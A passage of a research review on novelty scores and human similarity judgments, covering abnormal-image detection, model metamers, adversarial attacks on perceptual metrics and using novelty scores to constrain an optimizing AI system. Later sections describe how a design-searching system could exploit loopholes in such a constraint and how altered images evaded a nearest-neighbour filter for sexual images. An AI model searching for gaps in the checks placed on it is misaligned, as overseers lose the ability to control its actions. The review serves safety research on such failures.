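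### Memory is a poor substitute for ratings

How well people remember an object seems to be a poor measure of how strange they find it. Schiffer (2023), in *Psychology*, summarises a study by Max Kramer and colleagues that tested how typicality relates to memory, using 26,107 photographs of objects and 13,946 people. Overall, people remembered typical objects better, but for many kinds of object they remembered the less typical examples better.

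The two results can both be true because some kinds of object are more memorable than others. People remembered body parts better than car parts, for example. If the photographs of body parts were also more typical of their kind than those of car parts were of theirs, typical photographs would be remembered better overall, even if the oddest photographs within each kind were the most memorable.

A comparison between novelty scores and human ratings could go wrong in the same way. If researchers pool all the categories, a score could correlate positively with rated strangeness while ranking the items within every category backwards. They should therefore report the correlation within each category as well as the overall correlation.

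### Twenty-one reasons why a picture looks abnormal

Typicality ratings miss some kinds of strangeness, such as an ordinary car on the roof of a house. For *Toward a Taxonomy and Computational Models of Abnormalities in Images*, Saleh, Elgammal and colleagues (2015) collected 1,001 abnormal images, partly by searching the web for phrases such as "weird living room". They asked people what was wrong with the images.

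They first had four people look at the images and explain in their own words why any of them seemed abnormal, which produced a list of 21 reasons. They then showed the images to 60 people online, six for each image, who could tick as many reasons as they liked. The average answers describe each image by 21 numbers. When the researchers clustered the images by these numbers, they found three main groups of reasons:

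| Group | Number of reasons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 15 | Missing or misplaced part, strange material, weird colour, mixture of two kinds of object |
| Context | 4 | Strange location, size or pose, weird combination of object and scene |
| Scene | 2 | Strange event, strange scene |

Saleh and colleagues then tested several ways of separating these images from ordinary photographs. One was a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the vectors of normal images and treats anything outside it as abnormal. With vectors from a neural network, its AUROC was only 59.7%, not much better than guessing. When they trained a support vector machine on both normal and abnormal images, the AUROC rose to 85.2%. The vectors therefore contained information that separated the two sets, but an image's distance from the normal images was a poor way to tell which set it belonged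 to.

This result is more than ten years old and comes from one layer of one early network, so a nearest-neighbour score with modern features could do much better. But the 85.2% may be inflated, because the normal and abnormal images came from different collections, and a detector can get some of its score from differences between collections that are unrelated to strangeness.

Their own model reached an AUROC of 89.1% without training on any abnormal images. It estimates the probability P of each feature of an image and computes the feature's surprise as −log P. For example, if one living room in 1,000 contains a car and 80% contain a sofa, finding a car has a surprise of 6.9 and finding a sofa has a surprise of 0.2. The model calculates separate surprise scores for the object, its context and the scene. Leaving out the object score lowered the AUROC to 80.0%, leaving out the scene score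 lowered it to 86.4%, and leaving out the context score made almost no difference.

The comparison with the one-class method isn't entirely fair, because Saleh and colleagues gave their model the locations of the objects. They had to, since the object detectors of the time generally failed on abnormal objects. The model was also much better at detecting abnormal images than at identifying what was wrong with them. It chose the same main group of reasons as most people for 494 of 990 images, while always choosing "object" would have matched most people for 627.

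### Which kinds of strangeness change a whole-image vector?

Saleh and colleagues didn't report how well the one-class method did on each group of reasons, so we have to infer from the reasons which ones a distance between whole-image vectors could detect.

A distance measure should do best on strangeness that changes how a large part of the image looks. A car made of wood or covered in fur has an unusual texture almost everywhere, and most networks' features record texture. A car with a missing door handle differs from an ordinary one in only a few patches, so its vector may hardly change. Both are problems with the object, so the three groups don't correspond neatly to what a distance can detect.

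Unusual combinations are harder. Suppose a feature space has one number for each kind of object and one for each kind of scene, 1 if present and 0 if absent. The reference set contains cars on roads and sofas in living rooms. A car in a living room shares its object with some references and its scene with others, so its distance to the nearest one is √2. But if the reference set has no garages, a car in a garage is also at a distance of √2. The score therefore treats both combinations as equally new, although only the car in the living room is strange. Adding photographs of cars in garages to the reference set would help with the garage. Human similarity judgments about single objects wouldn't help, because they don't contain information about which objects belong in which places.

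An object's position may not affect the vector at all. A network that averages its features over the image can give nearly the same vector to a car below a house and a car on top of one. Saleh and colleagues' results suggest that position matters a great deal for recognizing a strange context. Their context score, when based only on the combinations of objects and scenes, separated images with a strange context from all others with an AUROC of 67.8%. Adding the object's location raised this to 82.6%.

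Strange events probably depend most on knowledge that isn't in the picture. A waiter bringing food to a guest and a guest bringing food to a waiter involve the same people, clothes and plates. A network might distinguish the two events if its features capture who is doing what to whom, but not if they mostly record which things are present.

### Asking multimodal models what is wrong

Recent research on odd pictures mostly uses models that can describe images. Much of it starts from WHOOPS!, a collection of pictures that violate common sense. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) gives the example of a candle burning inside a sealed jar, which is odd only to someone who knows that a flame needs oxygen. *Through the Looking Glass* (2025) mentions a picture of Einstein holding a smartphone, whose parts each look normal.

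*Don't Fight Hallucinations, Use Them* (2025) detects such pictures by using a multimodal model to list simple facts about an image. When the image defies common sense, the model tends to mix true statements with false ones, so some contradict each other. A second language model is used to find the contradictions, and many contradictions mean the picture is probably strange. *Through the Looking Glass* uses the same kind of list but trains a small classifier on it, which gave the best results on WHOOPS! at the time.

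This method depends on the multimodal model making mistakes. A better model might describe Einstein and his phone accurately, leaving no contradiction to find. However, it could probably answer correctly if asked directly whether the picture was strange.

WEIRD tests whether a model can tell strange pictures from normal ones. *Through the Looking Glass* introduced this set of 824 pictures, half strange and half normal, to extend WHOOPS!. According to *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025), WEIRD's creators used GPT-4o to generate new violations of common sense and descriptions of pictures showing them, turned the descriptions into images with DALL-E, and removed the bad images by hand. A model's score is the share of pictures it labels correctly.

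*CAVE* (2025) uses pictures from real life instead. Its annotations mark the anomalous part of each image and explain what is odd about it. Eight multimodal models had to describe, explain and justify the anomalies, which tests whether a model finds a picture strange for the same reason people do. A novelty score alone can't show this, because a detector might score a photograph highly for its unusual lighting without responding to the anomaly.

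However, WEIRD has only two labels. A penguin in flight and a child driving a car both count as strange, and the labels don't show which is stranger.

### Learning novelty from people's reaction times

Another approach is to use human behaviour to train a novelty detector. Huang, Prijatelj and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition*, studied networks that must name objects from known classes and reject objects from classes they were not trained on. The researchers measured 211,074 human reaction times, all for known classes.

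People saw five example photographs of one class, then had to find the first photograph of that class in a row of five others. Slow answers suggested that a photograph was hard to tell apart from other things. Reaction times varied little between classes but a lot between individual photographs, so the researchers used the average time for each photograph.

They then trained a network that has five exits, each with its own classifier. An image leaves at the first exit where the network is confident enough, so easy images can leave early and hard ones late. The researchers divided the human reaction times into five ranges and gave each photograph a target exit. A photograph that took people 5.5 seconds on average, for instance, should leave at the second exit. The loss for each photograph is

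(ordinary classification loss) + |target exit − actual exit|.

After training, the network treats an image as unknown if it isn't confident enough at any of the exits. The results, averaged over five runs, were:

| Training | Known classes named correctly | Unknown classes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 26.67% | 21.05% |
| Labels and an earlier reaction-time loss | 28.68% | 23.95% |
| Labels and target exits | 36.48% | 54.23% |

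The improvement is real, because accuracy on known classes rose too. Some of the rival methods in the study rejected more unknown objects by rejecting nearly everything. It is less clear that the human data caused the improvement. Target exits might help just by making the network spread its decisions over all five exits. Shuffling the reaction times among the photographs and retraining would test this, but the main comparison has no such control.

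The reaction times also measure how hard photographs are to recognise, which isn't the same as how strange they are. People might take longer to find an ordinary dog half hidden behind a sofa than to recognise a bright green one. Huang and colleagues counted an object as novel if its class was absent from training, so their results don't show whether the network would agree with people about which new objects were oddest.

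Response times can also give very different results from ratings. Günther and colleagues measured how long people took to tell apart the two photographs in each of 3,000 pairs that other people rated for similarity. Similarities from the network layer that best matched the ratings correlated at 0.774 with the ratings but only at 0.207 with the response times.

### Ink that detectors overlook

Some detectors miss things that seem obvious. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using only photographs without ink marks or colour charts. They then tested whether 40 detection methods flagged photographs with either.

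For most methods, black or green ink was harder to detect than red ink, even though it looks less like the reddish lesions in the training photographs. The AUROC of a nearest-neighbour score was about 86% for red ink but 70% for green, purple and black ink. Across the methods that use a network's internal features, the AUROC was on average 7.1 points lower when the ink or chart had a colour unlike the lesions. For methods that mainly use the network's confidence in its answer, the average difference was 1.5 points.

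To rule out differences between the photographs, Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts, changing reddish ones to black and others to the colour of a lesion, and the effect remained. In another experiment, they trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright, and then added small squares to new X-rays. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, by 6.31 points on average. When they darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to detect, by 4.28 points. The features the network had learned therefore affected which anomalies were easier to detect.

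They explain the effect by the directions in which ordinary images vary. Many methods count a difference for less if normal images already differ a lot in that direction. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, divides each squared difference by the variance of the normal images in that direction:

distance² = (difference₁)² / variance₁ + (difference₂)² / variance₂ + …

A difference of 3 in a direction with a variance of 9 adds 1 to the total, while a difference of 1 in a direction with a variance of 0.25 adds 4. In the lesion networks, colour differences tended to lie in high-variance directions, so a large change in colour could add little to the total. A nearest-neighbour score doesn't divide by the variance but can have a similar weakness, because an image that moves along a direction where the references are widely spread may still end up close to one of them. Removing the five directions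 most sensitive to the colour of the ink or charts narrowed the gap for several methods.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* lists only 22 photographs with red ink alone and 1,481 with purple ink. It also shows that the effect can disappear depending on which layer is used. On photographs of metal nuts, the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC fell from 71% for ink of a similar colour to 37% for ink of a different colour, but there were only eight photographs of each.

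The effect takes its name from an experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts and often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. Later research found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are attending to. The detectors fail in a similar way to people occupied with a task like this. But a person checking a photograph for anything odd has no competing task, and would probably notice black ink straight away. Nobody rated how odd the inks looked, and Anthony and colleagues measured the similarity of colours by their red, green and blue values, not by how people see them. So we can't say which inks people would find strangest, only that a novelty score can fall as something looks less like the reference set.

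### Definitions of "unusual" that start from people

Researchers usually call an image out-of-distribution if it differs from a network's training data. That definition is awkward for comparing networks with people, who don't have a fixed set of training images. Two studies instead base their definitions on human judgment or performance.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, say that a detector should reject an image when the network's answer differs from what people expect, and accept it otherwise. They tested this with 45 classifiers and 8 test sets, using human labels to represent people's expectations. A simple method that rejects images when the classifier's highest probability is low did about as well as more recent methods, and sometimes better. This suggests that some of the field's apparent progress came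 from how researchers scored the detectors.

The definition makes sense for an engineer who wants to avoid wrong answers, but it doesn't measure strangeness. Under it, the detector should accept a teapot with two spouts if the network correctly labels it a teapot, and reject an ordinary teapot if the network mistakes it for a jug.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, measure how far a set of distorted images is from normal by how much worse people become at recognising them. They convert each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)), so that changes near 100% count for more. The score is then

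(mean for distorted images − mean for undistorted images) / (standard deviation for undistorted images).

Suppose people recognise 95% of the undistorted images and 70% of the blurred ones. The converted values are 2.94 and 0.85. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the blurred images score about −4.2. This score puts blur, noise and low contrast on one scale. Xu and colleagues found that 65 kinds and levels of distortion, together with the undistorted images, fell into four groups of increasing difficulty, and that people were only guessing in the most difficult group.

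They used the scale to compare people's mistakes with those of networks. Models trained on both images and text made the most consistently human-like mistakes in the two middle groups, but no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. The kinds of mistakes people made depended more on how difficult the images were than on the kind of distortion. Difficulty is therefore useful for choosing fair test images, but it can differ a lot from strangeness. For example, a very faint photograph of a chair is hard to recognise but unremarkable, while a chair with human legs is easy to recognise and very strange.

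### Typical words and original ideas

Language models give similar results for the typicality of words. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, gave models sentence openings such as "A robin is a" and measured the probability of "bird". They compared these probabilities with 565 typicality ratings that Eleanor Rosch published in 1975. The correlations were between 0.24 and 0.41, and larger models generally did better.

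Part of this agreement may come from simple word patterns. A model that only counts sequences of up to five words had the lowest correlation, but several small neural networks were hardly better. People are more willing to accept that all birds have some property when they hear that robins have it than when they hear that penguins do. Misra and colleagues also tested whether the models show this pattern, and the agreement with typicality was again modest.

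These models are several years old and much less capable than current ones, but *From Tokens to Thoughts* also found weak agreement in 2025, using distances between vectors instead of probabilities. A language model may well call a penguin an unusual bird when asked, even if its vectors for "penguin" and "bird" are close together.

Psychologists have used distances between words to score originality for some time. In the alternate uses task, people think of unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick, and human judges rate how original each idea is. SemDis, a free tool that Roger Beaty and Dan Johnson described in 2021, instead scores each idea by the distance between its vector and the object's, averaged over several language models. "Grind it into pigment" should be further from "brick" than "build a wall" is.

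Distance predicts the judges' ratings poorly. *Beyond Semantic Distance* (Organisciak and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of scoring about 27,000 ideas from nine earlier studies. Existing distance-based systems correlated with the human ratings at only 0.12 to 0.26, explaining at most 7% of the variation. Language models that the researchers trained on some of the ratings correlated with others at up to 0.81, explaining up to about 66%.

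An idea's distance from the object could be a poor measure of its originality. "Photosynthesis" is very far from "brick", but it isn't a use for one. Distance also doesn't show how many other people had the same idea. "Doorstop" may be fairly far from "brick", yet it is one of the first uses many people think of. A nearest-neighbour novelty score, which compares each idea with a reference set of common answers, would correctly rate "doorstop" as unoriginal, so these results are only indirect evidence about such scores. Such a score would still rate "photosynthesis" as highly original.

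The models trained on ratings could learn that judges don't reward nonsense. Their success shows that people's ratings of originality are predictable from text, but not that better similarities would be enough to predict them.

### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies realigned a feature space with human similarity judgments and then tested its novelty scores against human ratings of strangeness. Muttenthaler and colleagues realigned the features but tested the scores against class labels. Saleh and colleagues asked people what was strange but used features without realigning them. Inbar and Golan came closest by reweighting features, but they fitted the weights to typicality choices, and the improvement didn't carry over to new data.

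Much of the material for such an experiment already exists. Researchers could collect ordinary photographs as a reference set for each of the 1,500 labels in Günther and colleagues' data. They could then compute novelty scores for each label's five test photographs, once with CLIP's original vectors and once with the gLocal version, and count how often the highest-scoring photograph is the one that people found least typical. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Comparing only photographs with the same label would avoid the problem with lemons and sofas.

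That would test typicality. Testing strangeness would require new ratings, because even the 1,001 abnormal images are labelled with the reasons they are abnormal, not rated for how strange they are. It would be worth analysing the object, context and scene groups separately, because human similarity judgments could plausibly improve the scores for odd materials and shapes, but there is much less reason to expect them to help with a car in a living room.

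## Stimuli built to make networks and people disagree

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from pictures that researchers collected without looking for a particular network's mistakes. A network can agree with people about almost all such pictures and still disagree about many others that rarely turn up. An AI system can find those rare cases when it searches for the best design whose novelty score is acceptable.

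Suppose a system can choose among a million screwdriver designs, and a novelty score wrongly accepts 500 that people would reject as strange. A design picked at random has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being one of these. But if the cheapest of them costs less than every proper screwdriver, a system that looks for the cheapest accepted design will choose it every time. The cheapest strange design is quite likely to cost less, since a strange design, such as the extremely tiny screwdriver, may be cheap because it leaves out something people care about.

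### Images on which two networks disagree

Accurate classifiers mostly agree with each other on ordinary test images, because they mostly give the correct answer. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore synthesized images on which two networks confidently disagree. In its simplest form, the score they maximize for networks A and B and the digits 7 and 3 is

min(A's probability for 7, B's probability for 3).

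If network A gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.9 and network B gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8, the lower of the two. The score is high only if both networks are confident. People can't agree with both, so any answer they give counts against at least one network.

In the first experiment, 30 people saw 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. When both networks were ordinary classifiers, the images usually looked meaningless to people. This was true even for a classifier that had also been trained on a wide range of images without digits, so training a network on many images it should reject doesn't necessarily stop it from classifying meaningless images as digits.

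The second experiment used small colour photographs and had 60 participants. In both experiments, no model predicted a person's ratings as well as the other participants' average ratings did. The best models had learned what images of each class look like, either in addition to or instead of learning how to tell the classes apart.

One of the nine digit models, closely related to a nearest-neighbour score, compares an image pixel by pixel with the known examples of each digit and adds up the similarities. It came second on digits but last on photographs, where comparing pixels works badly. So comparing an image with known examples can help reject nonsense, but only if the features are good enough. On ordinary digits alone, this model and the overall winner did worse than the ordinary classifiers, so a test without synthetic images would have favoured different models.

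Meaningless images are a slightly unfair test of a classifier, because it only has to choose between classes. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make images that resembled objects. They also used four classifiers with adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images correctly even when they have been slightly altered to fool it. Sixty people judged 1,008 images, with ten people choosing between two networks' answers for each image.

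| Used to predict each person's choices | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on images made to set them against another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four, on images made with other pairs of classifiers | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other adversarially trained classifiers, on all images | 60.7–73.2% |
| The majority of the other nine people | about 85–87% |

The four figures in the first row have to average 50%, because each image sets one network against another. They show only that none of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others. In a simulation where one of them did capture people's judgments, that network scored about 86% to 88%.

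The 17 other classifiers are better evidence of a general gap, because Reznik and colleagues hadn't used them to make the images. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that best resisted small alterations didn't agree with people any more often than the others did.

### Different images with the same vector

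Two pictures can look completely different to people but have almost the same vector in a network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, call such pictures model metamers, after mixtures of light that differ physically but look the same colour. They made each one by adjusting random noise until a network's activity at a chosen stage nearly matched its activity for a natural photograph. They then asked people which of 16 categories the result belonged to.

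Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs. People were less accurate at classifying those from later stages, and their accuracy was close to chance (about 6%) for the last stages, although the network still classified the images correctly. This happened with all ten standard image classifiers tested, and networks trained without labels gave similar results. Late-stage metamers from networks that recognise spoken words sounded like noise.

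This is worse for a novelty score than an error in a few distances. If the reference set contains a photograph of an ordinary screwdriver, and a patch of noise has the same vector, the noise is at distance zero from its nearest reference, so no threshold will flag it as novel. Realigning the feature space with a linear transformation such as gLocal wouldn't help, because Wx + b is the same for both images if x is. Real metamers match only approximately, so a transformation could separate them slightly.

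Including earlier layers in the distance, as LPIPS does, would make metamers harder to find. But it would also make the score more sensitive to differences people may not find strange, such as an unusual pose.

Adversarial training made the metamers much easier for people to recognise, while training on random alterations of the same size did not. But late-stage metamers remained harder to recognise than natural images in every network tested. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those more robust to small alterations did not reliably have more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant). A network's similarity to brain recordings was also a poor predictor of how recognisable its metamers were.

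Other networks mostly failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers, and those they did recognise tended to be ones that people also recognised. This suggests checking each item with a second network, which would probably give a high novelty score to a picture that fools the first. However, a search with access to both networks can look for pictures that fool both.

People might have metamers of their own, which researchers can't construct without detailed access to a person's brain. If so, some of the gap between networks and people would be normal for any recognition system. Feather and colleagues doubt this, because changes to training and architecture made the networks' metamers much more recognisable, so a recognition system can work without such peculiar metamers.

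### Small changes that move a distance a long way

The measured distance between two pictures can also change a great deal when one of them barely changes. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the NIGHTS triplets by slightly altering the reference picture to make each metric rate the wrong one of the other two as more similar to it.

They measured the size of an alteration by the length of the vector of pixel changes. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, an alteration of size 2 changes a typical value by about 0.005, or 1.3 steps on the usual scale of 255. People would hardly notice it. The table shows how often each metric still agreed with people:

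| Size of the alteration | DreamSim | DINO alone, trained on NIGHTS | LipSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 94.5% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 81.9% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 19.3% | 72.2% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 6.4% | 61.8% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so DreamSim's score of 0.9% means the alterations reversed nearly all its correct answers. DreamSim combines DINO with two versions of CLIP, yet it was easier to fool than DINO alone. Combining several networks therefore gives little protection against a search that can test all of them together.

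In another test, Ghazanfari and colleagues altered 500 photographs to move their DreamSim vectors as far as possible. Alterations of size 1 moved the photographs an average distance of about 0.6 from their originals, which is as far apart as DreamSim puts some pictures of entirely different things. A photograph of an ordinary screwdriver could therefore get a very high novelty score because of a change nobody can see.

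LPIPS has similar weaknesses, and even shifting an image by one pixel can affect it. R-LPIPS adds adversarial training to LPIPS in response. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, retested R-LPIPS on the damaged patches of BAPPS. Its agreement with people fell from 72.8% to between 7% and 12% under attack, depending on the kind of alteration.

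LipSim takes a different approach and limits by construction how far any alteration can move a vector. Its network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that if an image changes by an amount δ, its vector moves by no more than the size of δ. Since LipSim's vectors have length one, the distance from image x to any other image y has the same limit:

|d(x + δ, y) − d(x, y)| ≤ ‖δ‖.

A nearest-neighbour novelty score based on LipSim would have the same limit, because the score can't change by more than the largest change in the distances. If a picture of a spoon has a score of 0.56 and the threshold is 0.11, no alteration smaller than 0.45 can get the picture accepted as familiar.

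An alteration of 0.45 is tiny, though, since two unrelated photographs can easily differ by 50 or 100 on the same scale. One version of LipSim agrees with people on 82.9% of unaltered triplets. Its guarantee covers 66.4% of triplets for alterations up to 0.14, and only 23.5% for alterations up to 0.42. The guarantee therefore limits what someone can do by tampering with a picture, but provides almost no assurance about a system that designs a new object from scratch.

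### Does training on human judgments help?

DreamSim's failure suggests that close agreement with people on ordinary pictures doesn't make a metric hard to fool. Croce and colleagues separated the effects of human judgments and adversarial training by applying each to the same version of CLIP. In this test on NIGHTS, the alterations could change each pixel value by at most 4 steps out of 255:

| Version of CLIP | Agreement with people, unaltered | Agreement with people, altered |
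|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Trained on human choices | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 92.3% | 81.9% |
| Adversarially trained, then trained on human choices | 95.0% | 87.2% |

Training on human choices alone left the metric as easy to fool as before. Adversarial training made it much more robust and also brought it closer to people on unaltered pictures, even though that step used no human similarity judgments. This is an encouraging exception, because networks often become less accurate on unaltered pictures when they become more robust. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that mean nothing to people.

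They also tried a filter for sexual images that works much like a nearest-neighbour novelty score. It compares each picture with 1,500 labelled ones and gives it the label of the nearest. They then altered explicit pictures to resemble safe ones, by at most 8 steps per pixel value and without using the filter's reference pictures:

| Metric used by the filter | Explicit pictures caught, unaltered | Explicit pictures caught, altered |
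|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| DreamSim | 95.6% | 5.4% |
| Adversarially trained CLIP | 92.2% | 75.0% |
| The same, then trained on human choices | 85.0% | 78.8% |

Here the human choices improved robustness slightly but reduced ordinary accuracy by more. This is probably because the filter has to separate different kinds of pictures, which the NIGHTS choices don't cover. Judgments like those in THINGS might do better, but this experiment didn't test them. AligNet, which does use THINGS, improved accuracy on natural photographs that fool most networks, but those photographs are a fixed set and weren't chosen to target the AligNet networks' own weaknesses.

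*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) found a similar result in a broader comparison. It scored 118 networks on 106 measures from Brain-Score and tested their robustness to attacks that make small alterations to images. A network's average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Average similarity to human behaviour explained about 7% for the weakest attack and had no statistically significant relationship with robustness to stronger ones. However, a few individual measures predicted robustness well, including some that test whether a network classifies objects by shape instead of texture. Robustness may therefore depend more on a particular kind of agreement with people than on the overall amount.

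### Flagging strange items and restraining an optimizer

How much these failures matter depends on where the items come from. In a factory, faults happen by accident, and a scratch doesn't become more common because the camera tends to miss it. An AUROC measured on a representative sample of faults therefore gives a reasonable idea of how well the novelty score will work, and a few misses mean that a few bad screwdrivers get through.

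A conservative concept instead uses the score to constrain a system that chooses what to make. The average error then matters much less than whether any bad design passes and also does well on the system's objective. A more capable system will search more designs, so a score that constrained a weak system may fail with a stronger one. Under strong optimization, a constraint meant to prevent disaster must have no loopholes. Taylor and colleagues therefore regard a safety method as unsatisfactory in the long run if it depends on the system being unable to find a particular strategy.

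Taylor and colleagues feared that a system comparing only the features it had learned to keep would count weird objects as matches. Metamers are a clear demonstration of this loophole.

Many real uses lie between these two cases. Someone trying to get a picture past a filter is searching for loopholes, even if the filter's designers expected only ordinary pictures. If engineers train a design system by rewarding low novelty scores, the training will favour any design that gets a low score, including designs whose low scores are mistakes.

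A system that has to build an object and photograph it can't produce a patch of noise, which rules out many of the examples above. But Reznik and colleagues found plenty of disagreement among object-like images, so this restriction probably doesn't remove the problem. These experiments tested classifiers and comparisons between pictures. None searched for objects that get an acceptable novelty score but seem strange to people, which would be the most direct test for conservative concepts.

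### Three ways to make the constraint safer

Engineers could find the bad designs that pass and train the network to reject them. Taylor and colleagues point out that this requires correct labels for many weird examples, which people may find hard to judge, and that networks often have other adversarial examples after the training. Adversarial training has since improved both metamers and perceptual metrics considerably. But it usually covers only small alterations of natural images, and Reznik and colleagues note that it gives the network no direct guidance about anything further from those images.

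Another option is to search less hard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested having a system accept any plan that is good enough, but the first such plan it considers might still be an extreme one. Taylor and colleagues describe an alternative called quantilization, in which the system ranks the possible actions and picks at random from, say, the top 1%.

Suppose 10 of a million designs are dangerous but pass the novelty check. If one of them ranks first, a system that always takes the top-ranked design will pick it every time. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% chooses among 10,000 designs, so even if all 10 dangerous ones are included, it picks one only once in 1,000 tries on average. More generally, picking at random from the top 1% makes a bad outcome at most 100 times as likely as picking at random from the whole collection.

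The protection depends on the collection. A random choice from it has to be very safe, yet the top 1% has to be good enough for the task. A collection of human engineers' designs might work for screwdrivers, but it's much less clear where a suitable collection would come from for a task nobody has done before.

The system could also refer doubtful cases to people. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about a network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones, but had only learned that the Soviet tanks were photographed on sunny days. A better system would detect that it had no examples of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and refer such cases to a person. Under this approach, a conservative concept would include only unambiguously positive cases.

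A novelty score could help decide which cases to refer to a person, as long as nothing is optimizing against it. Once a system has searched for designs with low scores, a low score is no longer good evidence that a design is ordinary, and the designs that most need checking may never be referred. The usual guarantees for methods for deciding when to ask a person also tend to assume that new cases resemble the training data. That assumption fails when the cases depend on the system's own behaviour.

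People could instead check a random sample of the system's designs, whatever their scores. If one design in 20 were bad, a sample of 60 would include at least one bad design about 95% of the time. This works only for faults people can recognise, so it wouldn't catch the poisoned burrito.

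## Variation between people, cultures and contexts

People differ in which faults they notice. A carpenter checking a sample of screwdrivers might reject a handle that an office worker would accept. The data researchers use to align networks mostly obscure such differences. More than 12,000 people made the choices in THINGS, but a network fitted to those choices usually learns a single set of distances for everybody. For NIGHTS, Fu and colleagues dropped every triplet on which two people disagreed.

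Pooling people's similarity judgements can produce a standard that none of them holds. Suppose a tiny screwdriver differs from an ordinary one by 3 units of size, and a pink screwdriver differs from the ordinary one by 2 units of colour. For someone who gives size and colour equal weight, the tiny one is further away, at 3 against 2. For someone who counts colour double, the pink one is further away, at 4 against 3. The average distance is 3 for both, so a pooled score rates the two screwdrivers as equally novel, and neither person would agree with that.

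### How people's judgments differ

In this example, people use the same dimensions but weight them differently. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) tests whether real differences take this form, using ten public data sets with about 20,000 raters. The simplest model it compares gives everyone the same judgments. Another lets each person weight the shared dimensions differently. A freer one also lets a person reverse a dimension, for instance by preferring abstract paintings when most people prefer figurative ones. Given a few of a new person's judgments, each model had to predict the rest.

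For faces, changing only the weights was enough to adapt a model to individual people. In one set of odd-one-out choices, using 20 answers from a new person raised the accuracy of predictions of that person's choices from 58.8% to 65.0%. For face similarity, the personal model also predicted an individual's choices better than the majority vote of about 23 other people did. So at least some of the disagreement between people is stable, and a short test can measure part of it.

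Art ratings differed more between people. On the main dimension, which ran from abstract to figurative, 28% of 553 raters were on the opposite side from the majority. Overall preferences were opposite to the majority's for 9.6% of that sample, but for only 3.1% of 129 university students in Japan and China who rated some of the same works. The two samples may also have differed in age and recruitment, so the gap isn't necessarily cultural.

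These raters judged how much they liked the art, not how similar the works were. Two people can disagree about whether an abstract painting is better than a portrait and still agree exactly on how different the two are. A novelty score depends on how much weight a person gives each dimension.

An engineer couldn't guess those weights from someone's age or sex. Higashi found that the models' summaries of people's judgments contained very little information about such attributes, so the engineer would need a person's own answers to build a set of distances for that person.

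### Eight people's judgments and brain responses

Brain recordings might offer another way to find out how someone sees things. *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used data from eight people. Each had viewed thousands of photographs in a brain scanner and had arranged the same 100 photographs inside a circle, placing similar ones close together.

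Pictures that a person placed close together tended to produce similar brain responses in that person, although the average correlation was only 0.15. Chong and colleagues then asked whether two people who judged similarity alike also had similar brain responses. For each of the 28 possible pairs of the eight participants, they measured how well the two people's judgments agreed and how well their brain responses agreed. These two measures correlated at −0.19, which was not statistically significant.

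This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Even if the 28 pairs were independent, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.2 would fit the result, and they aren't independent because each person belongs to seven of them. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that brain scans can show how one person's judgments differ from another's.

A small number of judgments from one person helped DreamSim predict that person's other judgments. DreamSim describes each picture with 1,792 numbers, and Chong and colleagues fitted a separate weight for each number to each person's arrangement of 80 photographs. On the 20 photographs left out of the fitting, DreamSim's average correlation with the person's judgments rose from 0.245 to 0.314, and the correlation rose for all eight people.

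They also used DreamSim to retrain encoding models, which are networks that predict a person's brain responses to a picture. The table shows how well each model matched people's own judgments, and whether it captured which people judged alike:

| Model | Correlation with the person's own judgments | Correlation with the pattern of agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding model | 0.19 | −0.03 |
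| Encoding model retrained with ordinary DreamSim | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| Encoding model retrained with personalized DreamSim | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Personalized DreamSim alone | 0.31 | 0.77 |

A network can agree better with each person without capturing how people differ. Retraining with ordinary DreamSim brought the encoding models closer to each person's judgments but revealed nothing about the differences between people.

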